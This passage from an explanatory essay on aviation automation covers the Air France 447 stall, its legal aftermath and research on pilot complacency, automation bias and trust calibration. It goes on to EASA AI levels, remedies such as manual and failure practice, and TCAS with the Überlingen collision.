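| Time | Stall warning | Flight director bars | Pilot flying's stick |
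| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | Two short bursts | Hidden | Back |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Off | Visible, set to climb at 6,000 feet a minute | Forward at times |
| 02:10:51 to 02:11:40 | On | Visible, set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Mostly back |
| About 02:11:45 to 02:12:15 | Off | Hidden | Back and fully left |
| Shortly after 02:12:17 | On again | Hidden | Forward |
| 02:12:52 to 02:12:57 | On | Visible, set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Back |

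For almost 50 seconds, the pilot flying could hear a stall warning, which meant he had to lower the nose, while the flight director bars in front of him indicated a climb. The recorder data do not show whether he was following the bars. Switching off the flight director, a step in the unreliable-airspeed procedure, would have removed the conflict.

Other indications could have misled him. When a Pitot probe ices up on this model, the displayed altitude also drops by about 300 feet, which may explain why he first pulled back. Around the time the continuous stall warning began, an arrow on his speed display probably showed the aircraft accelerating, because one of the speeds had just jumped back to its true value. The pilots had no instrument showing the angle of attack, which would have made the stall obvious.

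The pilot monitoring had trouble seeing what his colleague was doing. The two sidesticks on an A330 aren't linked, so when one pilot pulls back, the other's stick stays still. The right-hand stick is also on the far side of the cockpit from the left-hand seat. At 02:11:37, the pilot monitoring announced he was taking the controls and pressed the button that gives his stick priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying so. Later, both pilots moved their sticks at the same time.

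### What the surprise was

Many accounts of flight 447 call it an "automation surprise". Woods and Sarter used the term eleven years before the crash, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), for situations in which the automatic flight system does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. The crew misunderstands what the system is set up to do, and usually discovers the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. In one typical case, an aircraft flies past the point where the crew expected it to begin descending.

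According to Woods and Sarter, such surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and there is weak feedback about what it is doing.

The autopilot's disconnection meets only the first condition clearly. It set off a loud alarm and a red message, and the pilot flying took the controls at once. Eleven seconds later, his colleague had identified the loss of airspeed readings. The autopilot had disconnected, as designed, because it lacked reliable data. The disconnection was certainly a shock, but it doesn't seem to have been hard to explain.

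The automation's next actions fit the definition better. The flight director returned in a mode that neither pilot had chosen, and only a small label showed which mode it was in. The tailplane moved ten degrees because the computers were still trimming the aircraft to match the pilot's inputs, and no alarm alerted the crew. The stall warning fits the definition only loosely because it isn't part of the automatic flight system, but its 60-knot rule is the kind of internal logic that Woods and Sarter had in mind.

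The crew may have been most surprised that the aircraft could stall at all. The pilot flying had learned to fly airliners on the A320 and then moved to the A330 and A340, all of which prevent a stall in normal law. The pilot monitoring read out the change to alternate law, which lacks this protection, so they had the information. But a pilot can know that a protection is gone and still not adjust, within seconds, how hard to pull on the stick.

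Woods and Sarter also described "going sour" accidents, in which a minor, recoverable event turns into a disaster through a series of misunderstandings between people and machines. The description fits flight 447, which lost its correct left-hand speed reading for only 29 seconds, but it also fits many other accidents, since few disasters look inevitable at the start. The idea is more useful as a warning to investigators. Woods and Sarter had heard designers respond to such accidents by insisting that the system "performed as designed", while others blamed excessive automation. They thought both responses wrongly judged the person and the machine separately. The stall warning shows why this is a mistake, since it followed its rules exactly, but those rules were not written for a crew in a deep stall.

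### Startle, training, displays and teamwork

Most of the causes the BEA listed were things the crew did or failed to do. The pilots made inappropriate control inputs, didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, were late to notice and correct the climb, and never diagnosed the stall. The BEA set up a human-factors group to explain this behaviour, and the group asked whether a different crew would have responded the same way.

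The best evidence on that question comes from thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen. None of the crews appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four didn't recognise the problem. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and except in a few deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The crews either held the attitude they already had or descended.

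These cases weaken the simplest version of the training account, that the pilots crashed because they didn't follow the procedure, since the other crews didn't follow it either. The BEA also compared statements from crews in seventeen similar events, only two of which were among the thirteen. Some of these crews had trouble choosing a procedure among so many warnings. Others saw no use in this procedure because they took its title to mean that the airspeed was in doubt, whereas they were sure theirs was wrong.

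Training could have prevented the climb or helped the pilots recognise the stall. Both first officers had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the BEA found that they had no training in the procedure, or in flying by hand, at high altitude. In cruise, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, so a pull on the stick that would be harmless after take-off can be dangerous at 35,000 feet. Pilots also learn to fear flying too fast, which they associate with vibration, but the onset of a stall causes vibration too. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of vibration three seconds after the continuous stall warning began.

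Startle convincingly explains the first few seconds. The BEA thought it played a major part in the pilot's excessive inputs and in the crew's failure to understand the situation. The emergency suddenly interrupted a calm cruise, and people often react to an unexpected alarm before they understand it. But the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the pilot flying had already brought the nose partly down. Startle alone can't explain why he then pulled back for most of the next minute and a half.

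The displays explain that later period better. The crews in the thirteen earlier cases all had similar displays, which shows that the design didn't make a crash inevitable. But none of them went far enough into a stall for the warning to switch off. A heavy workload can also stop people from registering an alarm, especially one that conflicts with what they see. Nine of the thirteen earlier flights had stall warnings, and many crews in the seventeen similar events thought the warning didn't fit the situation. On flight 447, neither first officer mentioned the stall warning.

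Another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, came closer to crashing in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two of its probes. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots responded by pushing forward hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The comparison with Air France 447 suggests that the first pull was survivable and that the response to the stall warning determined the outcome.

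Poor teamwork removed a chance to correct the error. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and said so, as pilots' associations want a second pilot to do. But he had to check a colleague who was the captain's relief, and the captain had left without specifying how they should divide the work if something went wrong. He spent part of the available time calling the captain, and took over only briefly, after the aircraft had stalled. Having two pilots at the controls and a third nearby did not prevent the crash, though a lone pilot who made the same inputs would have had nobody to tell him he was climbing.

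The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, many of them about the search for the wreckage, the recorders and air traffic control. The others evidently reflect a belief that the problem went beyond these two pilots. They called for regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, simulator exercises that surprise the pilots, and stricter criteria for relieving a captain. The BEA also wanted regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display, a dedicated message for failures of this kind, and changes to how the flight director returns and the stall warning switches off.

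### From acquittal to conviction

Air safety investigators look for ways to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame. French courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of manslaughter, and took almost seventeen years to reach a conviction.

Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in August 2019, but an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The court accepted that they had made errors of "imprudence" but found no indisputable causal link with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026), but they appealed ten days after the acquittal.

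After an eight-week hearing in late 2025, the court of appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists the faults on which the judges based the convictions. They held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

The judges found four faults at Airbus. It had not programmed a message explaining the cause of the failure, although there had already been incidents involving all three probes. It had not introduced a proper stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had been slow to inform airlines about the icing problem. And it had kept the failure's severity rating at "major" when it should have been "hazardous". They held that the higher rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded, and that the lower one kept EASA from ordering changes to procedures and training.

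Air France had failed to train its pilots for the situation and made poor use of reports from its crews, who had repeatedly encountered the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

Both companies had blamed the pilots. The court rejected the argument that pilot error broke the chain of causation, and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The ruling concerns legal responsibility, so it doesn't contradict the BEA's conclusion that the pilots' inputs caused the stall. In its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment for recognising that the accident was not an isolated human error. The union had joined the case as a civil party to defend the pilots' side.

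Some of the faults have a stronger link to the crash than others. A message naming the cause would probably have helped, because some crews in similar incidents had struggled to pick a procedure among so many warnings. It is less clear that a better stall recovery procedure would have saved this flight. The judges noted that experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but pilots can only use a recovery procedure if they realise they have stalled.

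On the day of the verdict, Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that the judgment contradicted the decisions of 2019 and 2023. Air France said it would appeal too, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The Court of Cassation reviews points of law rather than the evidence, but a lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible if the court faulted the verdict. The court did not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

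### More automation or better-practised pilots

Supporters of full automation can argue that flight 447 crashed because the automation disconnected. The BEA could simulate about 50 seconds of the flight with nobody touching the stick, and the aircraft stayed near its altitude for that time. A computer that held the wings level and kept pitch and thrust at their cruise values until the probes cleared would very likely have saved everyone on board. Such a rule doesn't need artificial intelligence, and an engineer could have written it in 2009.

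The computer has to detect when its data are bad, which is difficult. In two of the thirteen earlier cases, a crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that an autopilot might then move the controls in ways that didn't suit the aircraft's real speed. In two other cases the autothrust never disconnected, and the engines swung between 48 and 100 per cent of their rated fan speed as it responded to false readings. A system that keeps acting on bad data can also be fatal, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed.

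There is also a good case for giving pilots more practice. The crews in the earlier incidents needed no new equipment if they were in the habit of holding a steady attitude when the instruments disagreed, and most seem to have had that habit. Experiments can test whether pilots lose such skills by relying on autopilots. The recordings from flight 447 don't show whether this happened to its crew, because nobody knows how the same two men would have flown with more practice. Surprise is also hard to rehearse, since pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

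Both remedies could have worked, so the accident doesn't favour one over the other. It also isn't direct evidence about learned systems, because the A330 contained no machine learning. Engineers had written and reviewed the rules for comparing the speeds, bringing back the flight director and switching off the stall warning, but the pilots still couldn't work out what those rules were doing in the time they had.

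One accident can, however, disprove an assumption that something won't happen. Airbus had rated the loss of airspeed readings as only "major", which made sense if crews could reliably handle it. Flight 447 showed that two qualified pilots could fail to do so, with catastrophic results. One accident can't show how often that would happen. The thirteen earlier crews and the TAM crew all kept control, which makes the failure rate one in fifteen among these flights. The BEA left out other incidents for lack of data, so the real rate is probably lower.

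Even if only one crew in a hundred lost control after all three probes iced up, that rate would have been too high. To keep crashes below one per billion flight hours, such icing could occur no more than once in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, could have only one case every two and a half years. The BEA had studied four cases of lost airspeed from Air France alone.

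## How trust and attention change as the machine does more

Psychologists have used simulators to test whether pilots lose the ability to take over from automation they mostly watch. They give people automation to supervise, make it fail, and record who notices and what they do next. A single accident like Air France 447 can't show whether pilots in general lose this ability.

### Bainbridge's argument

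In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case that such supervision works badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but also drew examples from cockpits. She started with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates everything possible. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails, but automation undermines the abilities both tasks require.

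An operator needs manual skill to take over from the machine, and without practice the timing and size of their corrections suffer first. An experienced plant operator reaches a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections caused it.

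The operator also needs a current picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one before taking control. Pilots may have much less time. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit less than three minutes before impact.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm isn't working. If engineers chose a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, a supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

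Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously because automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot might hold the wings level against a worsening fuel imbalance until it reaches its limits, then disconnect and leave the pilot with an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors, who had once done the work by hand, were relying on skills their successors would never acquire.

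Bainbridge argued largely from what psychologists knew about memory and attention, so her argument doesn't predict how fast skills fade or how many failures people miss. Airline pilots also get more practice than her plant operators, since they usually take off and land by hand and rehearse emergencies in simulators. Supporters of full automation can accept nearly all of her reasoning and conclude that the human supervisor should be removed. Bainbridge expected people to stay, partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public wouldn't accept a high-risk system without them.

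### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

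Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) presented Casner and colleagues' result as a sign that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose critical thinking skills. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test the same pilots before they began using automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a greater loss of manual flying skill. They had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand and measured how far each strayed from the radio beam. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible if pilots who lack practice become less precise but can still control the aircraft.

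### Missing what the automation misses

Pilots can use their skills only if they notice that something is wrong. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant was then supposed to catch. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

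After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its misses, compared with 82 per cent for those whose system's reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people check automation too little because they assume it is working. When the participants had only the gauges to watch, the complacency disappeared and they caught misses very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

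The automation in this experiment was crude, missing one malfunction in eight even at its more reliable setting. Airline equipment fails much less often, which probably makes complacency more likely, although airline pilots have more training and more to lose. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem.

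The good results with a single task came from half-hour sessions with frequent malfunctions, so they may not apply to a remote supervisor who does nothing but watch. A supervisor on an eight-hour shift with perhaps no malfunctions would face the loss of attention that Bainbridge described.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots paid much more attention to basic information such as speed and altitude than to the labels showing the automation's active modes. They often failed to confirm a mode they had selected or to notice one that changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's path. Better vigilance alone wouldn't have helped in those cases, because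 the pilots didn't fully understand the modes.

### The false engine fire

Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking about it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the automation didn't report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction from the automation.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire had five indicators besides the warning message. They then displayed a false fire message with none of the five. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone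 wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many of the pilots apparently believed they had checked that the fire was real. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes a "phantom memory" in these experiments, in which pilots justified the shutdown by recalling confirming indicators that had never appeared. A pilot could defend the shutdown as the lesser risk, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy the aircraft, but many of them don't seem to have reasoned this way.

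#### What an imperfect aid costs and saves

Linda Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half had a monitor that told them what to do, and half had only the gauges and a map. She told the students with the monitor that it could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

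The monitor stayed silent on six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it didn't. At those rates, if all errors are equally serious, an aid is worth having as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. If errors made when the aid fails are a hundred times as serious as other errors, that limit drops to about one event in 400. So whether an imperfect aid makes flying safer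 depends heavily on how bad its rare failures are.

#### Whether a second person or a sense of responsibility helps

Skitka found that two-person student crews had no clear advantage over individuals in catching false instructions, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. These findings weaken the pilots' associations' argument about cross-checking, but only where both pilots are looking at the same automated message, since both can accept a false fire warning for the same reason. Explaining a decision to the other pilot is a different kind of check. The pilot in the Munich experiment who realised that Lisbon was closed did so while explaining the choice to the captain.

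Results on accountability are mixed. Mosier reports that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful. The results give some support to the associations' view that responsibility matters, but they suggest that a regulator can't make someone feel accountable just by naming them as responsible.

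### Routine gains against losses in a failure

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) made the main attempt to combine such results in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises as a system moves from gathering information towards deciding and acting, and as it does more of the work at each stage. More automation improved performance while everything worked. It also reduced workload, though somewhat less consistently. When the automation failed, people who had been using more automated systems knew less about the situation and coped worse.

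The losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. EASA's boundary between Levels 1A and 1B is at almost the same place. On this evidence, a pilot's ability to recover may begin to suffer as soon as the system gives advice, even though the pilot still has full authority. ECA and IFALPA's preferred limit of 1B is already past that point. They insist that the system offer options instead of a single answer, which may help because the pilot still has to make part of the decision.

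Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models or this evidence apply to complex workplaces, which they regard as different in kind from simple systems. They also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator and didn't find the expected trade-off. An airline cockpit is probably more like a control room than a laboratory task. But the experienced pilots in the false-fire and eye-tracking studies still made the errors that the laboratory work would suggest.

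### Pilots and controllers with AI assistants

Researchers have begun to test AI assistants with licensed pilots and controllers, but they have published little about what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL describes three prototypes from HAIKU, a European project. One directs a startled lone pilot to the instruments that matter, because startle typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. Another works out a diversion with the crew. The third handles repetitive tasks for a tower controller, who can veto some of its actions.

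Kirwan used these prototypes to test a list of 165 design requirements and found that the requirements gave the design teams useful ideas. Because this was a test of the requirements, it neither confirms nor contradicts the older findings on missed failures. However, Kirwan gives a reason to expect similar trouble. The calculations behind an AI's advice can be too complex for pilots to understand, however much training they get, so a pilot without an explanation has to either trust the advice or reject it. Kirwan also notes that the last big change in cockpits, the move to computer displays, led at first to a spate of accidents involving automation.

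*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly older experiment that is closer to the diversion example. In it, 32 professional pilots made diversion decisions with two kinds of AI support. One recommended airports, and the other supported the pilot's own assessment throughout the flight. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds. This fits the idea that people cope better when they keep doing part of the analysis, but it doesn't show how they would take over after a failure.

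### What calibrated trust means

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust can lead people to use automation where they shouldn't, while under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, can lead them to reject help they need.

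A pilot's trust has to match the system's reliability in each situation as well as on average. Suppose a runway vision system misses one van in a thousand in ordinary light but one in ten when the sun is low. A pilot who knows only the overall figure will over-trust the system at sunset and may under-trust it at noon. Lee and See call the ability to track such changes temporal specificity. Functional specificity is the ability to trust one function more than another, for example by trusting the system more to detect vans than to detect birds.

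People can base their trust on how the automation has performed, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. A pilot who has seen a system succeed fifty times but doesn't know how it works can't tell whether it can handle the fifty-first case.

### What the human must trust at each AI level

At higher EASA levels, the human has to trust a system that is harder to check, as in the landing with a van on the runway.

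| AI level | What the human has to trust | How the human could discover a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | The data: the display outlines every vehicle on the runway | By looking outside or at another source |
| 1B | The advice: a go-around is the right choice | By checking the reasons before acting |
| 2A | The execution: the system will carry out its assigned task as the pilot expects | By watching the modes and the flight path |
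| 2B | The shared judgement: the system understands the situation and the division of work as the pilot does | By noticing that the two understandings differ |
| 3A | The alert: it will sound whenever the supervisor is needed | Possibly not until after an accident |
| 3B | No human supervises the flight | From records, after the flight |

Data and advice are easiest to check because the pilot sees them before anything happens. The pilot may still not check them, as the false fire message showed.

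Pilots can rely on an autopilot to carry out an instruction only if they know which instruction they have given it. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators believed that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, where the same setting, "-33", meant 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, that is almost four times as steep. The autopilot carried out the instruction correctly, so the crew could have caught the mistake only by checking the mode or noticing the rate of descent.

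At 2B, the pilot also has to keep track of a changing division of work. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they have the same problems as a human team with no clear responsibilities. For example, the pilot might assume that the system is monitoring the runway when it is managing only speed and flaps, leaving the runway unmonitored.

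#### Why the alert is the hardest to calibrate

A remote supervisor at 3A has to trust that an alert means there is a problem and that silence means there isn't. The supervisor can investigate an alert, but silence looks the same whether the flight is safe or the system has missed the van.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 flight hours. The system raises an alert in 999 of every 1,000 such situations and gives a false alert once in 1,000 flight hours. Someone who supervises three aircraft for 800 hours a year covers 2,400 flight hours. That person would see two or three false alerts a year and a real emergency about once in 42 years. About 99 per cent of alerts would be false even though the system almost never misses a danger. Most supervisors would retire without seeing a real alert, and almost none would see a miss.

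False alerts make people slower or less willing to believe the next one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a flight-control task while using a traffic alert. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alerts less and did better at the control task, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. An engineer can reduce false alerts by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers, and the supervisor won't notice the change.

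The operator of a large fleet can learn more than one supervisor can. A fleet flying four million hours a year would have about 40 dangerous situations each year. If the system missed one in 20, the operator would see about two misses a year and could warn its supervisors. But if it missed one in 1,000, as promised, the operator would wait 25 years on average for one miss. A supervisor's trust at 3A would therefore rest mostly on the manufacturer's evidence and the regulator's approval, with very little personal experience to correct it.

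### What people say and what they do

In a survey published in September 2025, EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one scenario (EASA, 2025). They worried about the limits of AI's performance, data protection, accountability and safety, and about losing skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted robust regulation.

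EASA describes the average as cautious optimism, though 4.4 is only slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The two-thirds figure also sounds more negative than it is. If each respondent had a 13 per cent chance of rejecting each scenario, independently of the others, about two-thirds would reject at least one of the eight.

Passengers seem doubtful about aircraft without pilots. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54 per cent said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17 per cent said they were likely to. About half said they wouldn't buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. Such answers are a weak guide to what people would do once pilotless flights existed and people they knew had taken them. EHang's thousands of pilotless passenger flights show that some people will board, but the flights were short and the passengers had chosen the experience.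 They don't show whether an ordinary traveller would accept a pilotless flight across the Atlantic.

Attitudes are also a poor guide to how people use automation. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had sensible views on when an engine should be shut down. Skitka's students underestimated their monitor's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent.

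Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance helps explain these results. A person may doubt the automation but rely on it anyway because they are too busy to check it or because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. A regulator who wants to know whether pilots over-rely on an AI assistant should therefore have the assistant give wrong advice in a simulator and count how often pilots follow it. A survey about trust can't measure over-reliance, though it may show whether crews will switch the assistant off.

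### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Manual practice

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that wasn't possible. In 2013, the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support this, since recent practice distinguished the more accurate pilots. But if Casner and colleagues are right, pilots who switch off the autopilot but leave the map and flight management system on would not practise the skills that most need attention. They would also have to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without those aids.

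Practice can only partly prepare people for rare failures. Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses. A remote supervisor at 3A would also have few chances to practise on real flights, because taking control of a healthy aircraft over a data link adds risk.

#### Practice with failures

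Trainers can let people experience the automation's mistakes instead of just warning them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared these two approaches with 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had seen the system give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. This remedy is cheap because airlines already use simulators, but the effect might wear off after months of correct advice on real flights.

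#### Adaptive task sharing

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as the situation or the person's workload changes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues explain in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* that its supporters hope to keep the benefits of automation while reducing the drawbacks. The best evidence concerns a simple version that gives a task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a simulation like the one from 1993. People detected failures poorly during the first 40 minutes with automation. After they did the engine task by hand for ten minutes and the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures.

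By 2000, this effect was well enough established for Farrell and Lewandowsky to use it as a benchmark for a computer model of complacency in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. It seems useful on long cruises, when pilots have time to spare. It is less clearly useful in an emergency, because people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and Bainbridge doubted that they would cope well with changes they hadn't chosen. EASA's Level 2B would also allow tasks to be reallocated during busy phases of flight, and the ten-minute experiment provides no evidence about that.

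#### Displays of confidence

A system that displays its confidence lets a pilot trust it more in some cases than in others. ECA and IFALPA ask for such a display in their position paper on AI, and McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

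The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the network's accuracy. This evidence is unusually relevant because it involves experienced pilots, a learned model and actual flying performance. But the benefit depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. A learned model can assign very high confidence to its answer about an image unlike anything in its training data, and a pilot who has learned to rely on the display would then have a stronger reason to believe a wrong answer.

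## When a system should act first and inform the pilot afterwards

The remedies for over-trust all take time. A pilot needs a few seconds to read a confidence display, and longer to question a recommendation. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close a gap of five nautical miles in 20 seconds. When time is this short, a designer has to choose whether to involve the pilot or let the aircraft act and inform the pilot afterwards.

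The aviation industry has already decided several times whether a system should act before informing the pilot, and it has reached different answers. The systems in this section all follow rules that engineers wrote, so they have no EASA AI level, and the levels apply to them only by analogy.

### TCAS gives the instruction and the pilot flies it

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last safeguard against mid-air collisions when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to estimate their distance, altitude and closing speed. It bases alerts on the approximate time to the closest approach, which is distance divided by closing speed, so an aircraft closing quickly sets off an alert from further away than one closing slowly.

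According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a "traffic advisory" typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots then look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. A "resolution advisory", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, is an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. They reassess the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

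TCAS assumes that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds and accelerate up or down at a quarter of gravity. A climb advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, which takes about three seconds to reach from level flight. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft will have climbed about 460 feet by then. Each extra second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who spends ten more seconds checking with the controller will have climbed only about 210 feet.

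Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. For example, a stall warning takes priority over the advisory. This rule was much less clear in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

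| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb". The crew has just begun to descend | TCAS: "descend". The crew starts down about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
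| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
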